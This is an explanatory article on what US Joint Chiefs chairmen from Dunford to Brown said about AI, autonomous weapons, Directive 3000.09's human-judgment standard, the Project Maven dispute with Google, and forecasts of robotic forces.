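# Chairmen of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff on AI, autonomy and war, 2015–2026

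## What the chairman does, and the US rules on autonomous weapons

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces and the president's principal military adviser. Four generals have held the post since October 2015: Joseph Dunford, Mark Milley, Charles Q. Brown Jr. and Dan Caine. Over those years the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) brought AI into its intelligence work and targeting. All four chairmen spoke publicly about how AI and autonomous weapons would change war, about how far people should control lethal force, and about competition with China. As chairman, none of them commanded any forces, and other people made most decisions about military AI.

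### The office

Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the chairman advises the president, the defense secretary, the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. He heads the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose other seven members are the vice chairman and the chiefs of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and National Guard. They are also advisers, and if one of them gives the chairman a dissenting opinion, he must present it alongside his own.

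The chairman outranks every other officer, but the same law bars him from exercising military command over the Joint Chiefs or any of the armed forces. Operational orders run from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who each direct US operations in one region or one field, such as cyberspace. The chairman is not in this chain of command, but he usually passes messages along it. Caine wrote in his 2025 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General John Daniel Caine*, that communications between the president or the secretary and the combatant commanders go through the chairman unless the president or the secretary directs otherwise.

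The president appoints the chairman with the Senate's consent and can dismiss him at any time. Since 2019 the chairman has served a single four-year term, starting on 1 October of an odd-numbered year. The single-term limit does not apply in wartime. Before 2019 the term was two years and renewable, so Dunford had to be reappointed halfway through his tenure. An officer who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the term, so Caine's ends in late September 2027 unless the president reappoints him. The U.S. Code also restricts the job to former vice chairmen, service chiefs and combatant commanders, unless the president waives the rule. Caine, a retired lieutenant general whose last post was at the CIA, had held none of these positions and needed the waiver.

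| Chairman | Service | Appointing president | In office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Dunford | Marine Corps | Barack Obama (second term: Donald Trump) | 1 October 2015 – 30 September 2019 |
| Mark Milley | Army | Donald Trump | 1 October 2019 – 30 September 2023 |
| Charles Q. Brown Jr. | Air Force | Joe Biden | 1 October 2023 – 21 February 2025 |
| Christopher Grady (acting) | Navy | none; acted as vice chairman | 21 February 2025 – 11 April 2025 |
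| Dan Caine | Air Force | Donald Trump | 11 April 2025 – present |

Trump dismissed Brown less than seventeen months into a four-year term. For the next seven weeks Admiral Grady, the vice chairman, did the job.

### How a chairman can affect military AI

The chairman exerts influence mainly through advice. He gives most of it in private, so it leaves fewer records than his other methods and is the hardest to trace.

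One way the chairman exerts influence is through the budget. By law he identifies new capabilities that advances in technology make possible, and recommends investments and experiments to the secretary. The law also requires the secretary to issue written guidance each year, with the chairman's advice and assistance, from which the services build their budget proposals. The chairman contributes the Chairman's Program Recommendation, which Caine told the Senate Armed Services Committee "directly informs" that guidance. Once the services have drafted their budgets, the chairman tells the secretary how well they fit the national strategy, and he can propose alternatives. So a chairman who thinks the Navy is asking for too few drone boats cannot move the money himself, but he has at least two formal occasions to argue for more.

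The chairman's organization used to have bureaucratic leverage through joint requirements, the formal statements of what the joint force (the services acting together) needs. A council under the vice chairman reviewed the services' requirement documents through a system called JCIDS. The Pentagon abolished that system in August 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025). The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* directed the council to stop validating the services' documents as far as the law permits. A new board, led by the vice chairman and the deputy secretary of defense, now picks topics each budget cycle from a ranked list of operational problems. The replacement process took effect on 15 January 2026 under an instruction from the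 chairman, according to the Military Health System's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*. On paper, the chairman's organization loses the power to hold up the services' paperwork and gains a closer connection to the budget. It is hard to tell from outside whether the change gives the chairman more say over AI.

The chairman has more freedom over doctrine and concepts. He develops joint doctrine, the agreed guidance on how the services fight together, and sets policy for joint concepts, which describe how they might fight in future and which the forces then test in experiments. This is probably as close as he comes to deciding how troops use AI, but his personal role can be hard to identify. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*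 (Amoussou, 2026), a second-hand account of a Bloomberg report on internal documents. Amoussou attributes the approval to the department as a whole and does not single out Caine.

The chairman also testifies before Congress and, after informing the secretary, may make any recommendations to it that he thinks appropriate. By 15 February each year he submits an assessment of military risk, which is classified but has an unclassified summary. If he rates a risk as "significant", the secretary must send Congress a plan to reduce it. This is one of the few cases where the chairman's judgment obliges his civilian superior to act. His speeches and interviews have no legal force, but they are most of what the public can know of a chairman's views on AI.

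### The nature and the character of war

When senior officers discuss new weapons, they often distinguish the nature of war from its character, an idea they usually credit to Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian general and theorist. War's nature is the use of organized violence to impose a political will, which supposedly stays the same in all wars. Its character is how people fight at a given time, including their weapons, tactics, organization and training. Machine guns and aircraft gave the First World War a very different character from Napoleon's campaigns, but on this view its nature was the same, since states were still using violence to impose their will on each other.

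A general who says that AI is changing the character of war is therefore predicting large changes in how armies fight, without addressing what war is. Saying that AI will change war's *nature* is a much bolder claim, because it would require something like machines taking over the choices that make war a contest of human wills.

### In, on and out of the loop

People in this debate also often use three terms to describe a person's role when a weapon fires. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon needs approval to fire. For example, a warship's defense system in manual mode detects an incoming missile by radar, classifies it as a threat and computes an intercept, but doesn't fire until a sailor approves the shot. In automatic mode, the same system fires on anything that meets its settings while the sailor watches and can stop it, so the human is "on the loop." The human is "out of the loop"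 if nobody can watch or intervene, for example, because the weapon has flown out of radio contact.

The first two arrangements have existed for years. The Washington Times (2024) gave Israel's Iron Dome as an example of the first, since it tracks rockets and predicts their path but leaves the decision to launch an interceptor to a person. Its example of the second was US Navy ships whose defenses can detect, track and fire on anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft without a human command. The argument for automatic mode is that a crew may not have time to approve each shot when many missiles arrive at once.

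### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, signed a revision on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original, called the revision the first major update. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the 2023 version was still the latest in June 2026, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the policy.

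In the revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The word "can" matters here. The ship's missile defense counts as autonomous because it has an automatic mode, even on days when the crew keeps it in manual, and the sailor's ability to override it does not take it out of the category. (The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses a narrower term, "lethal autonomous weapon systems", for weapons with the human out of the loop.)

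A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a missile that an operator sends after one column of vehicles is semi-autonomous, while a missile programmed to find and hit any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous, though the two might carry much the same sensor. Software may also find, track and rank targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, to cyber capabilities or to unarmed platforms. Software that only recommends targets to people seems to fall outside it, however much it influences what they decide to strike.

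For the weapons it does cover, the main standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government white paper of 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The standard does not promise to keep a human in the loop, though many people read it that way, and neither the 2012 nor the 2023 text uses the phrase. In another paper, from March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) says the standard does not mean that a human is in the loop, because a person can assess the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and then let it operate autonomously.

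For example, a ship's captain who knows that no airliners are nearby and that an attack is likely may switch the ship's defense to automatic. By doing so, the captain exercises human judgment over the use of force once, in advance, for every shot that follows.

Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, took the same position in February 2024. He raised the question of whether there would always be a human in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think that's possible anymore." In his remarks to The Washington Times, he instead promised a responsible party who understands the technology's limits and answers for deploying it. Martell was speaking at a symposium that also dealt with office work, so his remark applied to more than weapons. It still fits the directive closely, since a person can be accountable for a weapon without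 approving each shot.

Liang notes that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition, and without one outsiders can't easily tell what would breach it. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) described the revision as making an obscure review process clearer and adding ethical principles. Under those principles, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

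### The senior review

If the policy restrains autonomous weapons at all, it does so through the review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Three must approve it again before the forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first round, they check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone and anything that is not a target, and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. In the second, they want evidence, including tests against an enemy's likely countermeasures and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon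 quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon both times. The standard allows some error, since the Department of Defense defines minimizing failure as cutting unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

Many weapons are exempt from this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attack and select only objects, not people, as targets. The warship's missile defense therefore doesn't need the review, even though it is an autonomous weapon. The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons aimed at equipment, such as some jammers, are also exempt. For all other weapons, the deputy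 secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

The 2023 text also omits an earlier safeguard. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon would not start choosing its own targets if it lost communications. The practical change may be small, because a drone built to choose its own targets after losing contact would still count as autonomous and need the review.

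The revision changed the chairman's own role more. Under the 2012 directive, a weapon under review needed the approval of three officials, including the chairman, so he could block it unless a waiver was granted. Dunford held that power for his whole tenure and Milley for most of his, until it passed to the vice chairman in January 2023. Neither Brown nor Caine has had it as chairman. The chairman still works on doctrine, training and requirements for autonomous weapons, and his staff and legal counsel have seats on the working group that supports the reviewers.

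There is no public sign that Dunford or Milley ever used the power. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. It also reported that a Pentagon official, asked about this at a January 2023 briefing for civil society, declined to discuss individual systems. Congress has since required the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report to them every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and tell Congress about any waiver.

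## Joseph Dunford, 2015–2019: China and the dispute with Google

Joseph Dunford, a Marine general who had commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, became chairman in October 2015. He made his main public remarks on AI in the winter of 2018–19. He argued that AI would help armed forces make decisions faster, and he accused Google of helping the Chinese military while turning down work for the US military.

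### Faster decisions

Dunford worried about the pace of war before he connected it with AI. In January 2017 he warned in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a US military journal, that the joint force would lose the ability to compete if it failed to keep up with the "speed of war" (Dunford 2017). In April 2018, *The Character of War and Strategic Landscape Have Changed* (2018) argued that although war's nature was constant, advances in space, information systems, cyberspace, electronic warfare and missiles had changed its character by making it faster and more complex. As a result, Dunford wrote, "decision space has collapsed", meaning that leaders have less time to work out what is happening and choose a response. He thought the United States could no longer count on recovering from a bad start, as countries could in past wars. He wanted senior leaders to receive intelligence already combined, so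 that they could follow a fight in real time.

The article describes a problem that AI might help with but does not mention AI. Dunford made the connection on 6 December 2018 at a Washington Post event, where the columnist David Ignatius asked him how AI would transform military power. He began with the speed of decision making, according to The Sociable's *‘Man-machine teaming’ is a ‘critical element’ in AI competition with China* (2018). He also called AI critical to protecting the military in cyberspace, and said that operating in very complex environments would take "man-machine teaming". He added that whoever had the advantage in AI, and could field systems that used it, "could very well have an overall competitive advantage".

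Dunford hedged this claim. He applied it only to a military that fields the technology as well as possessing it, and even then he said only "could". He gave no example of a decision that AI would speed up.

AI was also a small part of what Dunford said about competition with China in general. He said the United States had two great military strengths, its allies and its ability to send forces anywhere and operate freely once they arrived. He said China had watched the American campaigns of 1991 and 2003 and then built missiles, submarines, and space and cyber weapons to keep those forces out of the western Pacific. *Great Power Strategy Affects DOD Priorities, Allocations, Dunford Says* (Garamone, 2018) reported that the Pentagon had compared itself with China and Russia in 14 "competitive areas" and projected where each country would be in 2025. Dunford mainly called for the defense budget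 to grow by 3 to 5 percent a year above inflation. He repeated much of this in May 2019 in the Brookings Institution's *A Conversation with Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2019), where he did not bring up AI but advised his successors to choose quality over quantity if they could not afford both.

### Project Maven and Google's withdrawal

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, under Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work, to analyze drone video with AI. Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, and software that picked out vehicles, buildings and people could do some of that work. Google was one of the contractors.

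In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company pull out of its Pentagon contract. One concern was that the military could use their work in airstrikes that killed civilians. Google gave way and said it would not renew the contract. In June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was not developing AI for use in weapons.

Pentagon officials were surprised. Work said that they had picked Maven as the "least objectionable" job to offer Google, according to Breaking Defense. Officials argued that the software would show more clearly what the cameras were seeing, identify targets more accurately and so save civilian lives. This may well be right, but it concedes part of the employees' point, because software that identifies targets more accurately is helping people choose what to strike. Maven did not fire anything, however, so the employees were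 objecting to a use of AI that Directive 3000.09 seems to leave alone. (Whether an AI company can set limits on military use of its products came up again in 2026, in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.)

Google also stayed out of the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but it kept some ties to the department. About four months after the company gave up the drone work, Pichai quietly visited the Pentagon to smooth things over and met mostly with people from the intelligence office that oversaw Maven, according to GigaLaw's *Google CEO Visits Pentagon, Meets with Leaders for AI Drone Project* (2018). In March 2019 a Google spokesperson said the company was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and health care (Beech, Shepardson and Ali, *Trump discusses China, 'political fairness' with Google CEO*, 2019).

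### The complaint at Halifax

Dunford told the Halifax International Security Forum in Canada on 17 November 2018 that he had "a hard time" with companies that worked hard to get into the Chinese market but did not want to work with the US military. He did not name Google, but most listeners probably knew he meant it. Google was developing a search engine for China that would limit searches to topics the government approved, and was setting up an AI center in Beijing with hundreds of engineers. *Dunford* (Schogol, 2019) includes a longer version of the quotation, in which he added that sharing intellectual property with the Chinese was "synonymous with sharing it with the Chinese military".

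Dunford complained that American firms helped the PLA by working in China, where they could lose technology, and that some firms refused Pentagon work such as Maven. These were separate complaints, because a company could resolve one without resolving the other.

His message to the employees was that "we are the good guys" and that he was not asking them for anything unethical, illegal or immoral. At the Washington Post event three weeks later, he said he was not sure people at Google would enjoy a world order based on Russian or Chinese norms. These are reasonable replies to someone who doubts that the US military deserves any help, but weaker ones to an engineer who wants the country well defended and does not want to build software that finds people to bomb.

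### "Indirect" and "direct" benefit

The dispute became much more prominent on 14 March 2019, when Dunford appeared before the Senate with Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary. Shanahan's written testimony complained of companies that had ethical qualms about working for the Pentagon but kept working with China. Senator Josh Hawley asked which companies he meant, and Shanahan named Google. Hawley twice described Google as refusing to work with the department. Shanahan did not accept that word and said Google would not continue with certain contracts and lacked willingness to support the department's programs.

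Hawley then asked whether Google's work in China "at least indirectly" benefited the Chinese government, noticed Dunford nodding, and invited him to comment. In the Senate Armed Services Committee (2019) transcript, Dunford starts to say "direct", corrects himself, and says that the work "is indirectly benefiting the Chinese military", treating the government and the military as the same. A few sentences later, he said that "indirect" might not fully describe the situation and that "it's more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military."

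Dunford offered no new fact between calling the benefit indirect and calling it direct, which is a much more serious charge. Schogol's report the next day had "direct benefit" in its headline, and the day after that President Trump accused Google on Twitter of helping China and its military but not the United States. A week after the hearing, Dunford again said that Google's venture "indirectly benefits" the PLA, and his spokesman later used "indirectly" too. The stronger wording looks more like an impromptu remark than a settled judgment.

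### The argument and its weak step

Dunford explained his reasoning most fully on 21 March 2019, in an interview with CNN's Barbara Starr at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The official text is in *Selected Works of General Joseph F. Dunford, Jr., USMC* (2023). He said that a company doing business in China would typically have to accept a cell of the Chinese Communist Party inside it, and that this would lead to the company's intellectual property reaching the Chinese military. He saw no real difference between the party, the government and the military, so whatever one of them acquired was available to the others. He added that China's leader, Xi Jinping, was deliberately breaking down the barriers between industry and the armed forces under a policy of "civil-military fusion".

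From this Dunford concluded that AI ventures in China would help an authoritarian government control its own people. He said he had no doubt that the 6 percent of Chinese who belonged to the party would use technology to control the other 94 percent. He also concluded that the ventures would let the PLA exploit technology developed in the United States, reducing an American military advantage that he traced to the armed forces' partnership with US industry since the Second World War. FedScoop's *Gen. Dunford to meet with Google on its AI work* pointed out that he did not bring up Google's withdrawal from Maven this time. His argument rested instead on what American companies did in China.

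Google replied, "We are not working with the Chinese military." According to Defense One's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019), Dunford rejected this defense because he thought a company could help the PLA without dealing with it. He was right that the reply did not answer the charge of indirect help, because a company with no military customers in China can still lose technology to the military. But if "direct benefit" meant that Google was working for the PLA, the company denied it and Dunford produced no evidence to the contrary.

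Dunford did not explain how a company's technology would get from a party cell to the PLA. A cell gives the party a presence in a company, but it does not automatically give anyone the company's source code. Shanahan had been a little more specific at the Senate hearing. He said that state-owned enterprises made up $5 trillion of China's economy, that civilian technology passed to the military through "a direct pipeline", and that China also systematically stole American technology. But Google is not a Chinese state enterprise, so its technology would enter that pipeline only after a Chinese firm had obtained it. Theft does not depend on a company having offices in Beijing, because thieves can also steal from its offices in California.

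Neither man gave the senators an example of a weapon or other PLA system that had improved because of Google. Patrick Cronin, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute who shared their concern, told Schogol that the US government was only beginning to understand how the PLA gets access to information. If so, the PLA might have gained more than anyone realized, but it is also hard to see how Dunford could have known how much. He may have seen classified evidence, but in public he relied on how Chinese institutions work in general and did not trace anything from Google's Beijing center to the PLA.

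The strength of Dunford's case depends largely on what Google's engineers in China were doing. If they published their research, the PLA could read it wherever the engineers worked, and closing the Beijing center would not have changed much. His case would be stronger for unpublished code, or for skills that engineers later took to Chinese firms with military customers. The search engine fits his first concern better than his second, since censored search would help the party control what people read but would not obviously help the PLA fight. Dunford had good reason to call Google's work in China a risk, but he did not show publicly that the PLA had already gained from it.

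Dunford asked for a debate about the "second- and third-order effects" of doing business in China. He did not propose a ban, and as chairman he could not have imposed one. When Hawley asked at the hearing how the United States could keep its advantage in AI, Shanahan gave the policy answer. He said that the new budget request would double the department's investment in AI and that American talent needed to support the competition with China.

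### The meeting with Pichai

Dunford met Pichai at the Pentagon on 27 March 2019, at Google's request. According to Fox Business' *Trump says Google is committed to US not Chinese military*, his spokesman, Colonel Pat Ryder, confirmed only that Dunford had shared his concerns about US technology firms in China and about intellectual property "being indirectly shared with the Chinese military".

Trump met Pichai the same day and dropped his accusation. He tweeted that Pichai had said he was "totally committed to the U.S. Military, not the Chinese Military". In its own statement, Google described its "ongoing commitment to working with the U.S. government". Neither Ryder's account nor Google's statement mentioned any change to the company's business in China, where Pichai had said it would keep investing. Hawley was not satisfied, and the next day Hawley (2019), in *Letter to Sundar Pichai,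 Chief Executive Officer of Google*, called on the company to address its work in China publicly.

### Human control of lethal force

Dunford said little in these exchanges about who should decide to use lethal force. "Man-machine teaming" implies that people stay involved, but he did not say whether the person or the machine would decide to fire. When he wrote in his 2018 article that war is a violent clash of wills and that "the human dimension" ultimately determines whether a campaign succeeds, he was writing about the need for adaptable leaders, not about approving individual strikes.

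Dunford's emphasis on speed also leaves his position unclear, because AI could speed up decisions either by briefing a commander faster, which leaves the commander in charge, or by choosing targets and firing without waiting for anyone. His call for better information for senior leaders fits the first use, but he did not rule out the second. His opinion mattered in practice because autonomous weapons that went through the senior review still needed the chairman's approval.

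Two of Dunford's colleagues were more explicit. Ashton Carter, defense secretary until January 2017, said in September 2016 that there would never be true autonomy in the application of force, because humans would always be involved. Taken literally, his statement went further than the directive he had issued in 2012, which did not rule out autonomous weapons.

General Paul Selva, the vice chairman for most of Dunford's tenure, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of what happens when AI runs a machine that can kill people. In July 2017 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. He wanted to keep the ethical rules of war in place so that the United States would not release robots it could not control. He also expected a fierce argument within the Pentagon about taking people out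 of the decision to kill. Dunford's comments on decision speed and on Google do not show which side of that argument he would have taken.

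## Mark Milley and Charles Q. Brown Jr., 2019–2025: forecasts of robotic forces and the adoption of AI

Dunford had worried about American technology reaching the PLA. Mark Milley, the Army general who succeeded him in October 2019, said at a naval exposition near Washington that AI, unmanned systems, hypersonic weapons, biotechnology and 3-D printing were among the technologies that would change warfare, and that every country could already get them, according to Vergun's *Milley Discusses What It Takes to Remain World's Preeminent Fighting Force*. On this view, the advantage would go to whichever country learned to use them best.

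Milley repeated that argument throughout his tenure and added some striking forecasts. Charles Q. Brown Jr., the Air Force general who replaced him in October 2023, made fewer predictions and talked mostly about what the armed forces would have to fix before AI was of much use to them.

### Milley's argument

Milley gave the fullest version of this argument at the Ash Carter Exchange conference on 9 May 2023. *PRISM*, a US military journal, later printed an adapted text, *Innovation and National Security*. In it, Milley wrote that the nature of war was fixed but that its character was going through the largest fundamental change in recorded history.

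Milley began with survival, because soldiers have to survive to fight. Surviving is getting harder because sensors can now find almost anyone, anywhere on Earth. He counted satellites, fitness trackers, GPS watches and iPhones among those sensors. Armed forces can also hit what they see from farther away and more precisely than before, and hypersonic missiles let them hit it faster. Milley thought that these advances in sensing and striking alone amounted to a fundamental change. He had said the same at a Brookings event in December 2020, according to *Milley Makes Case for U.S. Military Keeping Up With Global, Technology Changes* (Garamone, 2020).

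Robots were next on his list, including uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. AI came last, but he called it perhaps the most powerful technology of all, because it would let a commander decide faster than the enemy. His main claim doesn't depend on AI, though, because the sensors and missiles would still be there if AI disappointed on the battlefield.

Milley illustrated the value of speed with a story about Napoleon, who slept badly, got up at two in the morning to write his orders, and had his marshals attacking while the British were still drinking their tea. Milley was describing what officers call the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), in which the side that completes the cycle sooner keeps forcing the other to react to a situation that has already changed. The story is historically doubtful, because Napoleon himself hardly ever fought the British on land before his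 defeat at Waterloo. It also leaves out the quality of the orders. Milley said that decisions had to be more accurate as well as faster, but he did not explain why AI would deliver both.

Milley's other analogy, which was more important to his argument, was the period between the world wars, when every great power had tanks, aircraft and radios. Germany was the first to combine them effectively, and by Milley's account it overran Europe in 18 months. The United States and the Soviet Union then had time to build up the industrial strength to defeat it. Milley doubted that the United States would get 18 months in the next great-power war, so he thought it had to work out the right combination of technology, training, doctrine and organization beforehand.

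He presented this as a way to prevent a war. He said China wanted to dominate Asia within ten years and overtake the United States as a global military power by 2049, but that war with China was neither imminent nor inevitable. In his view, seeing that US forces were ready to fight in the new way from the first day would deter Beijing. The plan for making them ready was the Joint Warfighting Concept, then in its third version, which described how the services would fight together.

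### Problems with the argument

Milley did not explain how he ranked this change above all earlier ones. He dated the last fundamental change to the years between the world wars, which leaves out nuclear weapons, although he discussed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the same speech. He also said that US forces would have to stay "invisible" and constantly on the move, but they cannot be invisible if sensors can find anyone at any time. He probably meant that troops could still avoid detection for long enough to matter, but in that case the change is smaller than he made it sound.

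New technology is also less certain to deter war than Milley suggested. He thought the advantage would be greatest at the beginning of a war. That could deter an attacker who expects to face a better-prepared enemy, but it could also tempt the side that is ahead to strike before the other catches up. In his own example, Germany's lead did not prevent war. In July 2024, after he had retired, Milley said he expected other countries to design their forces in much the same way, in which case any country's advantage might not last long.

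He was inconsistent about whether the advantage would be decisive. In 2020 he said that the country that mastered the technologies would have a "decisive advantage in the next conflict". At the naval exposition he called the advantage "perhaps decisive", and in 2024 "potentially decisive".

### A third of what?

Milley's forecasts of robotic forces changed considerably in less than four years. Each target year below is calculated by adding the interval he gave to the date he spoke.

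| Date | Forecast | Target years |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Tank units, air squadrons and ships without crews are "theoretically conceivable" | None given |
| December 2020 | Advanced societies make significant use of the new technologies in combination | About 2035 to 2050 |
| March 2023 | Much of the world's armies, navies and air forces are robotic | 2038, perhaps sooner |
| May 2023 | An air force, a navy and a tank force work wholly or partly without crews | 2033 to 2038 |
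| July 2024 | Up to a third of the US military is robotic | 2034 to 2039 |

In 2020 Milley said of crewless units, "I'm not saying it's going to happen". By the spring of 2023 he was saying that it would. His March 2023 forecast, made on a Eurasia Group Foundation podcast, covered militaries worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *Top US general predicts much of world’s armies, navies and air forces*. As he grew more confident, he predicted less extensive automation. His predictions went from entire squadrons without pilots to an air force that might be only "partially piloted", and then to a military that was at most one-third robotic.

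The May 2023 version of Milley's forecast is almost impossible to get wrong, because the US Air Force was already "partially piloted" when he spoke. It had been flying armed drones with no pilot on board for about two decades. A forecast of "up to" a third is also hard to get wrong, since a military that was 5 percent robotic would satisfy it.

Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* reported Milley's prediction that robots and other smart machines could make up a third of the US military, and that he thought the number of human troops would probably fall. A second Axios account of the event, *Gen. Mark Milley says we are amidst “the most fundamental change”*, added that the robotic third would span land, sea and air forces and be driven by AI. Neither account specifies whether he meant a third of the military's people, vehicles, spending or missions.

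The effect of making a third of the military robotic depends on what is counted. In 2023 Milley put the active-duty force at about 1.2 million. Replacing a third of those people with robots would remove 400,000 of them. If the force kept everyone and added robots until they were a third of the total, it would need 600,000 robots, and the Pentagon could reach that number by buying small, cheap drones without reducing any ship's crew. Making a third of all warships and combat aircraft robotic would cost far more and change the services much more.

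The earliest of these dates is 2033. Because he gave no unit of measurement, people may still disagree in 2039 about whether he was right.

### Ukraine: revolution or trench war?

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubted that war was changing as much as people like Milley believed. In his 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Back in the Trenches*, he argued that the war in Ukraine looked more like evolution than revolution. Tank losses were heavy, but they had been heavy in the world wars too. Some offensives broke through and others stalled, though both sides had drones and precision weapons throughout. Biddle attributed much of the difference to how well the defenders had dug in, spread out and kept troops in reserve, as armies have needed to do since 1917.

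That is a strong objection to the idea that sensors and precise weapons decide battles by themselves. Milley could reply that he never said they did, since his point about Germany was that armies with the same equipment get different results. The two men disagree mainly about whether the new equipment has changed warfare for every army, and less about what wins battles.

Later evidence has supported Milley on that question. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, who chaired the Ukrainian parliament's defense and intelligence committee, told *The New York Times* that drones were causing about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Earlier in the war, artillery had caused the most deaths. Small drones combine seeing and shooting, the first two parts of Milley's argument, and cost far less than the hypersonic missiles he talked about.

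But people were flying most of those drones by remote control, so they are weaker evidence for Milley's claims about AI. He seems to have been right that soldiers would find it much harder to hide. His analogy with Germany's fast conquests of 1940, in which the side that masters the technology first sweeps across a continent, fits Ukraine badly. Both sides had drones and kept adapting, and the front moved slowly. In the autumn of 2025, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, still compared the fighting with the trench warfare of the early twentieth century.

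### Milley on human control

In his 2023 speech Milley called war a decision made by humans. He was explaining why wars happen, and his statement would still be true if software picked every target. In the printed speech he does not discuss whether a person should approve each strike, or how the law of war would apply to a force with few people in it. The omission is odd because he was predicting crewless tanks and, until that January, had been one of the senior reviewers of autonomous weapons.

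Milley was a little more direct after he retired. "I lean toward humans in the loop," he said at an Axios event in July 2024, adding that people would have to come to grips with the issue over the next decade or so. This was a mild preference, and he did not say which weapons he meant or what might change his view.

Speed is the obvious candidate. If both sides have fast software, the side that waits for a person to approve each shot gives up some of the advantage he was promising. He did not say how he would reconcile speed with human approval. Axios wrote that US policy "requires a human to pull the trigger", but Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule.

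### Brown and "AI dust"

Brown already had a reputation for impatience when he became chairman. As Air Force chief of staff, he warned in his paper *Accelerate Change or Lose* that a major war could bring casualties on the scale of the Second World War. At his confirmation hearing on 11 July 2023, he told senators he hoped to bring the same drive for modernization to the whole joint force, according to DefenseScoop's *Gen. Brown vows to keep foot on the gas for Pentagon modernization* (2023).

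In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for General Charles Q. Brown, Jr., USAF*, Brown treated AI largely as a matter of training, testing and purchasing. He wanted military colleges to teach officers enough about automation to use it well, but said that commanders could not make use of the tools without professional knowledge of how the joint force fights. He thought AI might need new testing methods, and he could not think of any circumstances in which the forces should field a weapon without testing. He wanted systems with open, modular designs so that the Pentagon could upgrade them cheaply as the technology advanced. He recommended investing in cyber defense, space and unmanned systems to keep up with China's military modernization. He also wrote that future wars would still need troops who fight at close quarters, a view closer to Biddle's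 than Milley's was.

As chairman, Brown compared the excitement over AI with the excitement over cyber about 15 years earlier, when cyber had appeared on every PowerPoint slide as the answer to everything. He said in April 2024 at *Global Security Forum 2024* (2024), an event held by the Washington think tank CSIS, that AI was still at an early stage. The forces would still have to do the basic things they had always done, he said, and AI would help them do those things better. But he expected autonomy to be a "force multiplier". He explained that the military had plenty of data but often kept it on somebody's shared drive, where nobody else could get at it. He said software that could search the data and filter out deception would give everyone from senior leaders to front-line troops better options sooner.

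Two weeks later Brown said large language models were already sorting through the medical records of people who wanted to enlist and flagging things for someone to look at, according to Defense One's *There’s ‘still more work to be done’ for DOD on AI* (2024). This use is much more modest than the robot tank forces Milley forecast. It is also a good test of whether an organization can use AI, because the records have to be digital, the software needs access to them, and a person has to check what it finds. Brown did not say how often the models missed something or flagged a healthy applicant.

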